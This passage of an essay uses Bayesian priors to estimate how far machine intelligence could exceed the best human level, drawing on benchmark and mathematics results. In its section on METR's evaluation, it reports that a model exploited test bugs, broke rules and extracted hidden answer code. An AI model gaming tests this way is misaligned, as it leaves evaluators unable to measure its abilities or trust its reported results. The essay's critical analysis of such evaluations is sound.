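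These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are close to the best possible performance at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about self-interest, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from handing savings to a fraudster. Their prediction about forecasting allowed people to use simple tools. If the same applies to persuasion, the experiment wasn't quite the right test, because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves.

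Narayanan and Kapoor defended their general view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), but they published it in September 2025, before any of these experiments began. They plan to develop the argument in a book due in 2027.

### A biased sample of tasks

Reeves accepts that there is little room to improve on human forecasting but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about which tasks are the exceptions. AGI Friday predicts that AI will eventually be far better than people at most things, as it is at chess, and only slightly better at forecasting. We can't settle this by counting tasks because we don't have a fair sample of them.

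We know the best possible performance mainly for tasks with exact rules and few enough possibilities for a computer to check. Running a company, for example, has no exact rules and too many possibilities. If a machine beats people at a task, we know that people fall short of the best possible performance, but if no machine has, we can't tell whether people are close to it or machines are still bad at the task.

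Games are a particularly biased sample because people invented them and choose which ones to keep playing. Adults lose interest in tic-tac-toe once they can play it perfectly. When top checkers players began to draw too many games, tournament organisers started choosing the first three moves at random to make the game harder. Games that people still play seriously therefore tend to be ones in which even the best players could improve. Studies of perception have the opposite bias, because they test abilities that evolution has had a very long time to improve.

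The performance of experts in other fields is hard to interpret. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. One explanation is that people in the second group rarely get quick, clear feedback, so they don't learn from experience. In that case there could be a lot of headroom. Another is that share prices and human behaviour are hard for anyone to predict. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. This suggests that clinicians have some headroom, but a simple formula is a poor guide to how much.

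The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of task.

| Task | Measure | People | Ceiling or machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route through 100 points | Length, where the shortest is 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Changing attitudes by text | Points of agreement | 9.7 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Queen against rook | Moves to win | 50 | 31 or fewer | at least 1.6 |
| Raising donations | Extra pence per person | 6.6 | 21.3 | 3.2 |
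| Chess | Points from 100 games against each other | 1.7 | 98.3 | about 56 |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | Seconds | 30 | under a millionth | over 30 million |

The ratio is above ten only for chess, where small advantages add up over a game, and for arithmetic, where the measure is speed. The gap in chess would look much smaller if we measured it in pawns, and the gap in route-finding would look much larger if we measured it in seconds.

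We can't infer from any of these measures how much harder a scientific problem a machine could solve than the best scientist can. For machines with a data centre's power working on hard problems, it is therefore reasonable to leave the probability that the ceiling is more than ten times the best human level at 53 per cent under the share prior and 98 per cent under the log prior. For a particular task, we can often improve on a general prior. We should be much more sceptical of a claim that a machine predicts elections ten times as accurately as the best forecasters than of a similar claim about finding short proofs, because chance limits the accuracy of every election forecast, while a longer search can keep finding shorter proofs.

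## How much should the prior count when an AI is claimed to be superhuman?

The weakest claim is that an AI is superhuman at one named task, such as playing chess or persuading strangers by text, and direct tests can nearly settle it. A stronger claim is that the AI beats the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strongest is that a machine surpasses people by a vast margin, or could if someone built it. Judging that claim depends heavily on the prior for how far a mind can exceed human intelligence.

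Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a new program plays a certain game better than the champion. The program then wins ten games in a row. If the two were equally good and the game had no draws, this would happen about once in a thousand tries, but a much better player would do it almost every time. The probability that the program is better rises from 1 to 91 per cent, and after ten more wins it is above 99.9 per cent. Someone who began at 50 per cent would by then have reached almost the same probability.

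We could test for general superiority in the same way if we could pick tasks at random from a list of all cognitive tasks. A system that was superhuman at 95 per cent of them would pass 59 random tasks in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect record would be good evidence that the share was above 95 per cent. But nobody has such a list, and testers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. We therefore need a prior about how well a machine's performance on the tested tasks predicts its performance on the rest.

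A claim that an AI is vastly better than humans also depends on whether performance that high is possible. If the best possible performance is only twice the best human level, no machine can be ten times as good as the best humans, even if its makers report that it is.

### An update on headroom

Headroom is called large here if the ceiling is more than ten times the best human level. Suppose an AI gets a superhuman score that is ten times as probable if headroom is large as if it is small. Someone who gave large headroom a probability of 10 per cent before seeing the score started at odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by ten gives odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of 53 per cent.

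| Starting probability of large headroom | After one result | After two independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The people who started at 10 and 90 per cent are still far apart after one result but nearly agree after two, so the prior matters much less once there are several independent results.

A Bayes factor of ten is generous for most superhuman scores, however. A machine that scores r times the best human level shows that the ceiling is at least r times that level. If it shows nothing else, then under the share prior (which treats every share of the ceiling as equally likely) the Bayes factor in favour of large headroom is

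$$\frac{0.9}{1/r - 0.1}.$$

The factor is only 1.5 for the AI that changed attitudes about 1.4 times as much as the best debaters did. For the factor to reach ten, a machine would have to score about 5.3 times the best human level, or about 7.9 times under the log prior, which treats every order of magnitude alike.

### Results that share a flaw

The second result in the table lifts the sceptic from 53 to 92 per cent only if it is independent of the first. Suppose that a superhuman score has a probability of 50 per cent if headroom is large and 5 per cent if it is small. Let c be the chance that the second test shares a flaw with the first, so that it repeats the first result whatever the truth is. The Bayes factor for the second result is then

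$$\frac{c + 0.5(1-c)}{c + 0.05(1-c)}.$$

| Chance of a shared flaw | Bayes factor for the second result | Someone who started at 10% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 92% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 81% |
| 25% | 2.2 | 71% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 53% |

A 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw is enough to reduce the factor from 10 to less than 4.

A single flaw can invalidate several results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. It withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript, so counting the three as separate successes would have meant counting one argument three times.

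Tests can also share a weakness. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run as a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. When GPT-5 Pro took the hardest part, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI had trained its models on those problems, high scores from two of its models would be little better evidence than a high score from one. This is only a possibility, and Epoch AI can check for it because it kept the other 20 problems to itself.

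### How a test can hide or exaggerate ability

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model at the time had a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

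The Standard harness, which gave the lower score, is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person would also do worse at chess if they forgot their plans after every move and had only a notepad, so the Standard score probably understates the model's ability.

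Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement.

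Neither score shows that Astra is better than the best people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the baseline is the median of the players who completed each level, and ARC Prize drew them from about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. A puzzle champion would presumably beat that median too. People can also solve every game, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show how much better than people a mind could be. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

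Cheating makes some results even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long people need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI itself runs. Sol often exploited bugs in the test or broke its rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

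| How METR treats the cheating | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, and METR considers none of them robust. The middle estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The test also has a ceiling, since only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

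METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In other words, METR's prior did most of the work because its measurement was too uncertain to do much. That seems right to us, but a reader who distrusted the trend would have had little reason to accept the conclusion. (Even a horizon of 270 hours wouldn't have made Sol superhuman, because people can do the same tasks if they have the time.)

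Sometimes the people announcing a result misread it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of the papers that solved them.

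### Problems that nobody has solved

If people can already solve every problem in a test, a machine can at best match their accuracy, although it might be faster. Open problems don't have this limit, because a machine that solves one has done something nobody is known to have done. The problem might still be easy, since some stay open only because hardly anyone has tried them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the Erdős problems AI had already solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

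For a harder test, Bloom chose 68 problems he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 then open in his catalogue. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, at launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the other four models solved none.

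Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Altogether it solved five of the problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, while 172 attempts at most of the others all failed. One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and their largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. The cheaper of its two disproofs cost $405, so it didn't count towards the official score.

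Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure how fast AI improved, because the 2 were solved by one model on a fixed budget, while the 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost.

A low score on this test can understate ability, because writing a proof in Lean may be far harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the written proof was 18 pages, while the Lean version that followed took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of those lines proved an earlier result that the 18-page proof could simply cite.

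The problems aren't fully independent either. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say it would be surprising if a single insight solved all seven, but if it did, we should count that as closer to one success than seven.

Announcements by AI companies usually lack a fixed list of problems like Bloom's. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the costs and how much humans helped. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems for its October release. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. If each group settles one problem, the model solved about one in eleven.

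Unreported failures matter a lot for judging how reliable a model is, but much less for judging headroom, because a correct proof is correct however many attempts came before it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) likewise treats the early solutions as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

### Checking the proofs

All of this depends on the proofs being correct. About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to be right or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew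 three manuscripts and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations.

Lean checks only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. The written paper can also differ from the code. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument.

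OpenAI also says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't check it. A company might announce such a proof whether it is right or subtly wrong, so the announcement alone should have a much smaller Bayes factor than a proof anyone can check.

The best-checked result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the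 hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof.

These checkers provide nearly independent evidence. Programmers wrote them in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Suppose someone expected only one in 10,000 announced proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis to be right, and a wrong proof to pass all these checks one time in a million. If a proof passed, that person should be 99 per cent sure it is right. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

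By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians (Business Standard, *Riemann puzzle*). Nobody fully understands the proof yet, which is a reason to doubt how much mathematicians will learn from it, but not a reason to doubt that it is correct.

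The proof's implications for headroom are less clear. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand, so the achievement belongs to both. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking its 900 pages. If Masullo's proof is correct, a person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI, and Claude's success is weaker evidence that machines can solve problems humans can't.

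The difficulty of a proof has no agreed unit, so any Bayes factor here is a judgement. Suppose we take the mathematics of 2026 to show that machines can reach twice the best human level on hard problems. The formula above then gives a factor in favour of large headroom of 2.25 under the share prior and about 1.4 under the log prior. For machines with a data centre's power, this raises the probability of large headroom from 53 to 71 per cent under the share prior and from 98 to 99 per cent under the log prior.

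### Extraordinary claims

Many people respond to talk of superintelligence with the rule, popularized by Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule is sound if "extraordinary" means that the claim has a low prior, but it doesn't determine which claims have low priors. A claim with a prior probability of p needs a Bayes factor of (1 − p)/p to reach even odds, so a claim with a prior of one in a thousand needs a factor of 999.

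The prior hardly applies to a claim that an AI is superhuman at a single task. Machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades and have since passed the best people at many other tasks, so another such claim is not extraordinary. If the claim is that an AI exceeds humans by a vast margin, how much the prior should count depends on which prior is used. The table uses the log prior with an upper bound of a million times the human level.

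| The ceiling is more than | Share prior | Factor needed for even odds | Log prior | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the best human level | 10% | 9 | 83% | none |
| 100 times | 1% | 99 | 67% | none |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 999 | 50% | none |

The claim that the ceiling is more than 1,000 times the human level is extraordinary under the share prior, but has a probability of about 50 per cent under the log prior. A sceptic who demands extraordinary evidence for it is therefore relying on something like the share prior, and has to explain why that is the right way to measure our ignorance. Saying that the burden of proof is on the other side isn't enough, because "humans are within 10 per cent of the ceiling" is also a claim about the world, and its probability under the log prior is only 0.7 per cent.

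People who are sure that vast superintelligence is possible have to meet the same standard. Someone who starts from the share prior needs a total Bayes factor of 891 to become 99 per cent sure that the ceiling is more than ten times the human level. For machines with a data centre's power, the factors so far are 5 for the advantages of hardware, 2 for the steep rise from apes to humans and 2.25 for mathematics. They multiply to about 22, which raises the probability to only 71 per cent. Most of the confidence must therefore come from a different prior, such as the log prior, and people who use that prior have to defend it too. Its high starting probability comes largely from the upper bound of a million, which is a guess.

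Confidence in a much higher ceiling is even harder to justify. The evidence so far mostly helps us tell whether the ceiling is near the human level or well above it, and gives little reason to prefer 1,000 times the human level to 20 times. Under the log prior, a ceiling above 1,000 times the human level starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and no amount of this kind of evidence can raise that above 60 per cent.

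After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. A prediction made in advance deserves more weight than an interpretation made afterwards. The proof was a surprise, since Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list of seven would be solved by the end of the year. But people could have underestimated the AI or overestimated the difficulty of the problem. If the Riemann Hypothesis was easier than everyone thought, proving it is less impressive, and Masullo's draft makes this explanation more plausible.

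### What is possible and what people will build

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) names only two things he is confident no machine will ever do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, and compute a function that no ordinary computer could compute even with unlimited time and memory. He notes that many narrower predictions of what machines would never do have failed, including one that no machine would beat a top professional at Go. Fox's two limits also apply to people, so they leave open how much more intelligent than people a machine could be.

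The probability that a vastly superhuman machine exists by a given date is the probability that it is possible, multiplied by the probability that someone builds it by then if it is possible. If these are 71 and 30 per cent for 2040, the product is about 21 per cent. Someone could be nearly certain that such a machine is possible and still think it very unlikely to exist by 2040, because it might be too expensive, too hard to design or illegal.

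Evidence about one of these probabilities may be weak evidence about the other. The surprise over the Riemann proof is a good reason to expect difficult mathematics from AI sooner, but a weaker reason to raise estimates of the ceiling on machine intelligence. If 2040 arrives without a vastly superhuman machine, someone who gave a 71 per cent probability that one is possible, and a 30 per cent probability that people would build it by then if it is, should lower the first probability only to 63 per cent. Someone who also started at 71 per cent, but was 90 per cent sure that people would build it by then if it was possible, should lower that probability to 20 per cent.
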